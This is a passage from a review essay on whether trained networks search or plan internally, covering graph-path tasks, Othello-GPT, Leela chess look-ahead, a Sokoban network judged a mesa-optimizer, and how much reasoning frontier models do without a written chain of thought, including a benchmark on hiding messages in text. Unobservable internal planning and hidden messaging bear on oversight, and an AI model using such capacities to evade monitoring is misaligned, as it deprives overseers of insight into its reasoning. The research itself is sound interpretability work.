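In the networks that failed at four steps, the share was almost exactly that, at 0.34 with three branches, 0.25 with four and 0.20 with five. It was substantially higher in the networks that succeeded with three or more branches. In the successful networks with four and five branches, earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to edges progressively closer to the source, as one would expect if the network traced the path backwards.

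Stars with two branches are an exception, because the share stayed at about one half whether the network succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network can follow one branch forwards and, if that branch doesn't reach the target, choose the other by elimination.

This evidence suggests backtracking but doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't replace activations or redirect attention to check whether the answer depended on the pattern. They also looked only at the last position, so they would have missed any lookups the network made elsewhere in the input and passed on. The attention analysis covers only the small transformer. For the language models, the main sign of backtracking is how often they named nodes on the correct branch.

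If the interpretation is correct, the small transformer ran a short sequential procedure through its layers, which suggests that a transformer can use a step-by-step method when it has enough layers for the steps. Li and colleagues found no sign of such a procedure in the networks that tracked reorderings, but those networks had 12 layers for 100 moves, whereas this one had eight layers for three steps.

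Success on star graphs is also weaker evidence of internal search than the word "planning" implies. A network can solve the task by following the only path back from the target, without generating alternatives or comparing them by an objective. It must link several lookups in the right order, as a search would, but it doesn't have to choose between plans.

### Models that outsiders can't fine-tune

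Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, so they turned off its hidden reasoning and prompted it to answer directly. Without examples, its average skill was 0.96 at three steps, 0.86 at four, 0.46 at five and 0.19 at six. Three solved examples in the prompt raised this to 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. With examples, the model beat chance at seven steps but not at eight.

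These results are weak evidence about whether a model can discover the strategy from answers at one depth, because GPT-5.4 didn't learn it that way. It used whatever it had learned in training, which could include similar puzzles of many depths or worked solutions to them. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would achieve, because fine-tuning matched or beat prompting with examples in every other model they tested. This is reasonable but gives no upper bound, and they acknowledge that they can't test directly whether the limit disappears in stronger models.

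The tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were also small. Each model answered 100 questions per type of graph, compared with 2,048 for the Qwen models, so it needed a much higher score to count as better than chance. By the paper's criterion, GPT-5.4 failed at six steps when given no examples. But judging by its scores, it answered about 207 of 500 questions correctly across the five numbers of branches, while guessing would have given about 138. That gap is far too large to be luck, so the model had some ability at six steps that the separate tests were too small to detect.

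The fine-tuning of GPT-4o has a similar weakness, since it used only 100 training graphs at each setting. Xu and colleagues think more data wouldn't have changed much, because the open models were trained on 20 to 100 times as many graphs and still went abruptly from near-perfect accuracy to chance. But they don't rule out that more data would have made a difference.

OpenAI has since released stronger models, but there seem to be no star-graph results for them. The closest evidence comes from questions that chain several facts together. Subramani estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage roughly four to five steps on these questions without writing anything down, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers aren't comparable with star-graph depths, because the model also has to recall a fact at each step, whereas a star-graph prompt contains every edge. They do suggest that the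 number of steps models can do without writing them down is still rising from one model to the next.

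## Graph connectivity and learned parallel search

A network can solve a star graph by following a single path back from the target. In most graphs, paths fork and rejoin in both directions, so there are many to follow, and most don't connect the start to the target. Following them one after another could take far more steps than a transformer has layers. The alternative is to extend paths from every node at the same time and join them where they meet.

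Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that small transformers can learn a method of this kind. They used directed graphs without loops, in which each edge leads in only one direction. The network received a shuffled list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and had to output the next node on a path to the goal in one forward pass. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. (A search can stop early once it has ruled out all the wrong branches.)

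### Merging what each node can reach

In the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues propose, the vector for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention picks a node at the edge of this set and merges that node's set into it. Take a chain of nine nodes, 1 → 2 → 3 → … → 9, with 1 as the start and 9 as the goal:

| Layer | Set for node 1 before the layer | What attention merges into it | Set for node 1 after the layer |
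|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Node 2, from the edge 1 → 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | The set for node 2: 2, 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | The set for node 3: 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | The set for node 5: 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

Every other node's set grows at the same time, so the set for node 5 already extends to 9 when it is combined with the set for node 1. After four layers, the vector for node 1 records that node 9, eight steps away, is reachable. A fifth layer would extend the reach to 16 steps, and in general ℓ layers cover 2^(ℓ−1) steps. An associative scan also doubles its reach with each layer, but it combines positions a fixed distance apart. Here the edges are in random order, so attention has to find the right partner from the contents of the sets.

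Suppose node 1 also has an edge to a side branch, 1 → 10 → 11 → 12. Of the sets for nodes 2 and 10, only node 2's comes to include 9, so the next node must be 2. The network explores both branches in the same four layers. The method also works in reverse, with each vector storing the nodes that lead to its node.

To check whether trained networks work like this, the researchers changed individual attention weights to find the ones that affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to find what information those weights depended on, and used the results to reconstruct the flow of information for 2,000 graphs. They counted a graph as explained only if an unbroken series of merges led from every node on the path to the final output. The algorithm explained almost all the graphs in the successful networks, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. In one network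 that worked backwards from the goal, nodes on the path copied mainly from the node one place earlier in layers 1 and 2, two places earlier in layer 3 and four in layer 4, the same distances as in the table. A second network seemed to mix the two directions.

These interventions are stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, but the analysis discarded any operation that didn't fit the proposed algorithm. As Saparov and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore can't rule out that the networks also used heuristics on some graphs.

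### Training graphs without easy cues

Whether a network learned to search depended on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs of up to 41 nodes, the lookahead is usually one or two and almost never more than six. A network trained on 883 million such graphs did badly at a lookahead of five, even though that lookahead sometimes occurred in training.

The researchers therefore designed a "balanced" set of graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. Each graph had a correct path and wrong branches that were at least as long. They also added a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with varying numbers of edges, so that a network couldn't find the path by counting the edges at each node. A six-layer network trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on new balanced graphs, random graphs and star graphs. The small network that Xu and colleagues trained on star graphs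 failed at four steps, but it had seen far fewer graphs, all of the same depth.

Another network, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing larger. Six layers could cover 32 steps if every merge combined the largest sets available, but trained networks often merged smaller ones. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so they could solve those graphs without extending their reach as fast as possible. The algorithm works at any distance if the network is deep enough, but the learned version failed at longer distances because training covered only limited ones.

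Larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger networks didn't help. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an intermediate plateau sooner, but network size had no clear effect on how much training was needed to get past it. The results were similar when the researchers wrote each edge as an if-then sentence and asked for the next step of a proof.

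The networks were deep enough for this task, since five layers can handle 16 steps and the lookahead in a graph of 31 nodes is at most 15. As with star graphs, they could represent a solution, but training often failed to find it. The networks were all small, though, and the researchers leave open whether much larger networks or a curriculum of gradually harder graphs would do better.

### Writing out the search

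Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out the steps helps. They trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then returns to the last fork. Given the graph and the nodes visited so far, the network had to output the next node. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the task still became harder for the networks as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples, but this didn't make up for the extra computation per example.

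In another version, the network first selected a visited node that still had unexplored edges, then named an unvisited node that one of those edges led to. Networks did well at the first step but poorly at the second when the graph was large. The second step is only a lookup in a list of edges, so the difficulty seems to come from the length of the list.

Language models that write out long reasoning have made similar mistakes. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Accuracy fell abruptly, typically at lookaheads between 100 and 200, and sooner when the start had more branches. The researchers read 20 reasoning texts in which R1 wrongly concluded there was no path, and in 15 of them R1 had missed an edge it needed. The models also failed on very long chains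 with no branches, but they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the chain's edges in order.

Both models are well behind current ones, so the distances at which they failed are out of date, but the type of error is more informative. A written search needs one lookup after another, each lookup gets harder as the list grows, and missing a single edge can make the search miss the only path.

### A reach of 3^L

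The networks in these experiments often failed to learn a method that they had enough layers to carry out. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied what a network learns when its training graphs exceed what its layers can handle. Their networks receive a table showing which nodes of an undirected graph share an edge, and must output whether a path connects each pair of nodes. A graph's difficulty depends on its diameter, the number of steps between the two connected nodes that are furthest apart.

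Ye and colleagues used a simplified transformer for their proofs, with only attention layers, each of which appends its result to the vectors instead of adding it. With L layers, this network can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, or 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

The reach triples because an attention layer uses the vectors three times, twice to compute the scores and once as the content to copy. Suppose each node's vector lists all the nodes within r steps. Two nodes get a positive score if their lists overlap, which happens when they are at most 2r steps apart. The first node then copies the second node's list, which reaches r steps further, so the first node's list now covers 3r steps. In matrix terms, let A be the table of edges, with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for every node paired with itself. The entry of A^k for two nodes is positive exactly when they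 are within k steps of each other. One layer can compute A · A · A = A³, and a second can compute A³ · A³ · A³ = A⁹.

They also proved that every L-layer network with no negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. Trained networks had the same limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

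### How unsolvable examples teach a heuristic

Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes. On new random graphs, it almost always judged correctly, for every pair of nodes, whether the two were connected. But it failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on nearly all made of two separate ten-node cliques (groups of nodes that all share edges with one another). The chains are nine steps long, so the network had enough layers to solve them.

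The researchers attribute the failure to a heuristic based on node degree, the number of edges a node has. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges probably both belong to the largest connected part, so predicting a path between them is usually right. In the graph with two cliques, every node has nine edges, so the heuristic wrongly predicts paths between the cliques.

In the simplified transformer, they proved that under natural symmetry assumptions the weights split into two parts. One part passes information only along edges and can carry out the exact method. The other ignores where the edges lead and uses totals based on node degrees. Both parts grow at the start of training, because both give the right answer for easy pairs. What happens next depends on the training graphs:

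- If a graph is within the network's reach and has several separate parts, the degree rule predicts paths that don't exist, and the resulting errors weaken it.
- If a graph is connected but its diameter is beyond the network's reach, the exact method misses the most distant pairs. The degree rule gets them right, so training strengthens it.

A model whose training set has many graphs of the second kind therefore learns the degree rule. The proof covers random graphs and non-negative weights, and it requires the penalty for false connections to outweigh the reward for correct ones.

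This suggests leaving out of training the graphs that a network can't solve exactly. When Ye and colleagues trained the ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs with diameters of at most 9, it succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two cliques. A small share of larger-diameter graphs did no harm in the simplified transformer, but removing too many graphs was harmful. One-layer networks have a reach of 3, and those trained only on diameters of up to 2 did not generalize to longer chains.

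Harder examples pushed the network away from a general method here, because it could only improve on them by guessing well. This can't explain why the networks of Saparov and colleagues failed on larger graphs, since they could in principle have solved them. A difference in the input may matter more. The networks of Ye and colleagues start with a complete list of each node's neighbours, whereas those of Saparov and colleagues have to assemble the lists from shuffled edges.

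### Grids and chains

A network that always deals with the same graph may not need to trace paths. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on one fixed graph at a time. Given only two nodes, the network had to output whether a path led from the first to the second, so it had to learn the graph from its training pairs and store it in its weights. The researchers tested it on pairs they had left out of training.

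Some of the graphs were grids. In a two-dimensional grid whose edges all point right or up, a path exists from one node to another exactly when the second is at least as far right and at least as far up as the first. A network that learns two coordinates for each node can therefore answer with two comparisons, however long the path is. On a grid of 100 nodes, accuracy was nearly perfect, and larger networks did better. On 100 nodes arranged in ten separate chains, accuracy was only about 80%, and larger networks did no better.

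Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are harder because they have no such simple set of coordinates. One coordinate is indeed too few, but two are enough. For the chains A → B → C and D → E → F, we can use these:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second coordinate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both coordinates rise along a chain, but going from one chain to the other raises one coordinate and lowers the second. The rule for grids therefore gives the right answer for every pair, and the same trick works for any number of chains.

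The number of connected pairs in training may matter more than the number of coordinates. A 10 × 10 grid has 2,925 pairs with a path from one node to the other, while ten chains of ten nodes have 450. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes but close to 100% for 200 or more. Roy and Saparov point out that longer chains provide more examples of connected nodes. Accuracy fell further when they divided 100 nodes into 15 or 20 chains. They did not examine the vectors that the networks learned, so the idea that the networks use coordinates is still a guess, even for grids.

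### Shortest paths in very wide transformers

Finding the shortest path is harder than finding out whether a path exists, because it requires comparing lengths. Davidovich and Ringel (2026) included this task in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, a study of which tasks transformers can extend to inputs of any size. They say a transformer captures a task if, after training on inputs up to some size, it needs only a few extra examples to handle larger ones. This number may grow only logarithmically with the increase in size, so inputs 100 times larger may need twice as many extra examples as inputs 10 times larger.

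In their experiments, transformers captured sorting and induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copying what followed it), but not shortest paths. For shortest paths, the number of extra examples needed grew faster and faster with the size of the graph, even in networks with 40 layers.

The theory in the paper covers transformers with infinitely wide layers, which can represent practically any function. Davidovich and Ringel proved that such a transformer still can't capture a task if solving typical inputs of size T takes substantially more than T³ operations. With a further assumption, the limit falls to about T². The T² limit rules out parsing sentences with context-free grammars, on which the transformers also failed in practice. The theory doesn't explain why they failed in experiments on shortest paths, which ordinary algorithms can find within T² operations.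 These limits apply to the total number of operations, while the limit on depth applies only to operations that have to follow one another.

### Whether parallel reachability is search

In computer science, path-merging would count as search. Breadth-first search, a standard method, also finds every node reachable from a starting node, going one step further in each round. Path-merging explores wrong branches as well as the right one, it works on graphs the network has never seen, and its answer changes when the goal changes.

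It can even fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an internal search for outputs or plans that score well on an internal objective. On this reading, the candidates are the nodes next to the start, and the objective scores each one 1 if it leads to the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

A stricter reading of the same definition excludes path-merging, because the network never assembles a plan and rates it. It builds a set of reachable nodes for every node, including those unrelated to the goal, and then checks which sets contain the goal. In the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues, the whole procedure is repeated matrix multiplication. The sets don't record routes or their lengths, so the network can't use them to prefer a good route to a bad one. Training didn't require such a preference either. If a graph had several paths to the goal, Saparov and colleagues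 chose one at random as the training answer and accepted any of them in tests.

The two readings differ only slightly. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a network that writes out a depth-first search and looks ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can check whether a move leads to the target within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 129 for ten. If several moves pass this check, the network takes the first one in a fixed order, even if another offers a shorter path. The paper separately considers a policy that explores the same graph but compares candidate nodes by their distance to the target and always moves to the closest one.

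The stricter reading seems more useful for questions about the goals of trained systems. Path-merging shows that a transformer can explore many alternatives in one forward pass, so having few layers is not a good reason to think it can't. But in these experiments, the goal is part of the input. The networks therefore need no lasting objective of their own, and the results give no evidence of one that could differ from the training objective. A network that had learned to find shortest paths in unfamiliar graphs would be a clearer case of choosing between plans, but Davidovich and Ringel's transformers failed to learn this task.

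## Looking for internal search in game-playing networks

Games come closer than graph problems to testing whether a network chooses between plans, because a good move depends on what can follow it. But a network has to compute the position before it can plan, and that can take more steps than the network has layers.

### Reconstructing an Othello board

In Othello, each move flips any line of enemy discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, takes a list of moves from a game and predicts which moves are legal next. A game can last 60 moves, so replaying it move by move would take far more than eight layers. Even so, linear probes on a late layer can recover whether each square is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it. Editing the activations until the probes give a different board changes the network's predictions to match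 that board.

Researchers who examined the network in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. The first two layers carry out one such rule. If someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, these layers shift the estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning held by the opponent of the player whose turn it is. This is often right, because a move to the edge can capture the discs beside it. But the rule only checks that B4 and C4 hold discs, not whose they are, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't. The network then needs more layers to reach the correct board.

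The researchers also found neurons that detect legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching off those in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves that earlier ones promote. The network therefore uses these patterns, but most of the neurons have only a small effect.

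The study was an interim report, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm. Readers replied that local rules may be close to the best this architecture allows. Early layers can't use the board state that later layers computed at the previous move (the problem Mozer and colleagues described), so the network has to work out each flip from half-finished estimates. A general rule for legal moves would also need a separate check for every square in the same forward pass, so it might save little.

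Another reply was that even an ordinary program would look like many unrelated checks if a network ran it in parallel. If a short description can generate the whole set of rules, the rules amount to a parallel form of an algorithm. The study doesn't show whether such a description exists.

Othello-GPT learned from games of random legal moves, so looking ahead would not have improved its predictions. The rules it learned are evidence about state tracking, and a network trained to win is a better place to look for search.

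### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a deep neural network. In normal play, the network guides a separate program that searches through possible continuations. The researchers studied the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move in the vectors for the squares involved.

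Each player's turn counts as one move here. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), a black pawn takes it (the second), and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate (the third). If White couldn't follow with the rook move, the knight move would only lose the knight.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't know which continuation to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles.

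For activation patching, they changed each position slightly, in a way that upset Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

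One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the paths that a knight, bishop or rook can take. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles.

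Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

### Calculation or stored patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by the LessWrong writer p.b., argues that all these results also fit a network that has memorized patterns spanning several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice could include the condition that a rook can reach h4. The network would then depend on h4 without a general procedure for playing through moves.

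To test this, p.b. used the network's other output, its estimate of who will win. A player who sacrifices a knight because they have seen the checkmate should be confident of winning. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. In 1,274 of them, White could force mate in fewer than ten moves.

Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But it put White's chance of winning at only about 40% on the mates it solved, compared with about 30% on those it missed, and this estimate varied little with the length of the mate. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to almost zero, even in problems that Leela solved. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones are harder to calculate.

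According to p.b., this rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's strength, though the network may still look ahead occasionally. A researcher on the look-ahead study replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move only because it looks natural. The study had used the weaker network to remove such cases. The researcher also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

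The two studies also tested different distances. As Jenner and colleagues count moves, a mate in two takes three and a mate in eight takes 15. A network that looks three moves ahead should have low confidence on a mate in eight, but low confidence on the shortest mates is harder to reconcile with look-ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead Leela looks. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle. A probe on Leela predicted the seventh move better than a probe on a random network, but with low accuracy, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit. The head in layer 12 responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they involved moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. That looks more like a reusable mechanism than a separate memory for each sequence, although the mechanism depended on the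 type of position and was especially important for checkmates.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is the most direct evidence that Leela compares one continuation with another. Still, Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

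### Right answers that the last layers override

Leela's mistakes don't always mean look-ahead failed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to find the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong.

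Patching and probing gave similar results on puzzles the network got wrong and on those it solved. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the failed puzzles, compared with 90% on the solved ones. However, the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87% of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

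Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets. It nearly always preferred the correct move, so the training objective doesn't favour the mistakes. A more likely cause is a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. They don't show how the network implements this preference, but their results show that a wrong move is poor evidence that look-ahead is absent.

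### Learning from a search engine's judgements

A network can also play well by learning the results of searches that another program ran beforehand. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind took positions from 10 million online chess games and had the Stockfish engine rate every legal move, which gave about 15 billion ratings. They then trained transformers to predict the rating from the position and the move.

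The largest network had 16 layers and 270 million weights. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

The network rates one legal move per forward pass, so choosing a move takes about 30 passes in a typical position. A small program outside the network then picks the move with the highest rating. A version that names the best move directly needs only one pass per position. In a comparison of small networks, that version solved 66% of puzzles and the version that rated moves solved 83%, though much of the gap probably came from the move-naming version having far fewer training examples.

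The large network has several weaknesses:

- It doesn't know which positions have already occurred in the game, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.
- In winning positions, many moves get the top rating, and it may drift between them without finishing the game. On Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked completely winning.
- It makes occasional tactical mistakes. Its rating against other chess programs was only 2299, although the two groups of players are hard to compare.
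- Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per move, solved 99.8% of the puzzles.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the depth of a small network while keeping its number of weights the same. It solved about 80% of puzzles with eight layers, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. A network that spread a search over its layers might be expected to keep improving as layers were added, but keeping the number of weights the same also meant making the layers narrower. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the network's activations, so their study shows only that strong play is possible without a search program outside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network so similar to Leela's may have learned to look ahead internally.

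Tests on unfamiliar positions give some idea of what such a network learns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed every training position that had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The network's moves were still legal in 97% of such positions, but they were among Stockfish's ten best only 43% of the time, compared with 94% in ordinary positions. Its accuracy fell much less on puzzles, where it chose the best move 68% of the time with extra pieces and 71% without.

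In Chess960, which shuffles the starting back-row pieces, the network was weaker than programs that search. This suggests its strategy depends more on familiar positions than its grasp of the rules does. The result doesn't rule out internal search, because a search would also choose badly if it relied on learned judgements of unfamiliar positions.

### Plans that form over several steps in Sokoban

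The clearest evidence of plans inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The studies use a recurrent network called DRC. It runs three layers three times before each action, for nine layers of sequential computation, and carries its internal state over to the next action. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

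In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

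They then edited the activations to make the network take a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts when the edit changed the player's path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when it changed a box's path. Edits in random directions worked much less often, so the plans guide the network's behaviour.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Six extra steps of thinking time raised the share of puzzles solved by 4.7%. The network often walked in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that circling gives it more time to compute.

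But the researchers reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no sign that it held multiple plans at once or assigned a value to each.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a selection mechanism in the same network by studying its weights. Part of the network's state is a set of grids with one number for each square of the board. In some grids, a high number means "push a box on this square to the right", and other grids cover the other directions. Learned weights extend a route by a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it so that another route can replace it.

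Two competing routes from a box weaken each other until only the stronger remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It comes closer to being one than path-merging in graphs does, since path-merging records what is reachable but doesn't choose between routes. It is less clear whether the network has an objective. Training penalized every step, but the numbers in the grids don't measure a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. The choice therefore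 depends partly on which route connects first, rather than on a comparison of the routes' scores.

DRC also makes this kind of planning easier than an ordinary transformer does, because it reuses its weights and feeds output from its late layers back to its early ones. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network.

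### When researchers find no search

Each method in these studies can miss a search that takes a different form from the one it tests for:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring playing strength | Whether the moves are good | How the network chose them |
| Testing unfamiliar positions | Whether skill carries over | A working search with poor judgements |
| Probing | Future moves in a form the probe can read | Plans in another form, and whether the network uses what the probe reads |
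| Patching and removing connections | Whether the output depends on a particular part | Information spread over many parts |
| Reading out earlier layers | First moves that later layers reject | Plans that never affect the preferred first move |
| Studying weights | How routes grow and compete | Anything in the parts not yet explained |

The two studies of the same Sokoban network show how a search can go unnoticed. The first looked for a separate value for each plan, but the network seems to compare routes square by square. Similarly, Cruz used patching and found no significant direct effect of the opponent's replies, although probes could predict those replies. Look-ahead may also be active only in some positions. The single attention weight in Leela's layer 12 had a large effect in little more than a tenth of the puzzles, which researchers had chosen for their difficulty, so a test on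 ordinary positions might well have missed it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a search that a language model writes out as evidence of how it chooses its move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examines language models that wrote out trees of possible moves. Shallow search best explained the models' choices, and the deeper branches seemed to play no part. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model played a game on a three-by-three board. Given a board with one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square but still chose the best move.

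To show convincingly that a network doesn't search, researchers would need a fuller account of what it does instead. p.b. thinks this would take either control over the training data in several training runs or much better tools for studying networks. The Othello researchers planned to try rebuilding their network by hand from the rules they had found. If the rebuilt network made the same predictions as the original, including the same rare mistakes, those rules would account for nearly all of the original's behavior without a hidden algorithm.

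## What large language models manage without writing out steps

The networks in the last section each play a single game, so researchers can measure their internal computation by counting how many moves ahead they look. A large language model answers many kinds of questions, so researchers can instead stop it from writing out steps and estimate how long the tasks it still solves would take a person.

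### Horizons in minutes

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. METR measures AI agents that can write as much as they like. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff applied the same idea to models that must answer without a chain of thought. Their post summarises the June 2026 paper *Think Fast*.

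They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. We can write such a curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the curve gives one half. If h is 3 minutes and s is 0.55, a model solves about 78% of 18-second tasks and 22% of half-hour tasks, so a horizon is not a sharp limit.

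Some of the human times came from existing data or small trials. For the other benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of measured ones. Ward and colleagues allowed for errors in these times when they calculated their uncertainty, and they found roughly the same trend using only questions with measured times.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. A second measure of the horizon uses the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's older model o3-mini needed to solve a question. GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon in tokens doubled every 437 days.

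Progress is faster when models can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for agents on software tasks. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. Written steps matter less on easy problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into one written step. Despite the error, the small model Gemma-2-9B still reached the right answer 94.5% of the time on school mathematics, but only 37.4% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

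### A model that outgrew the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
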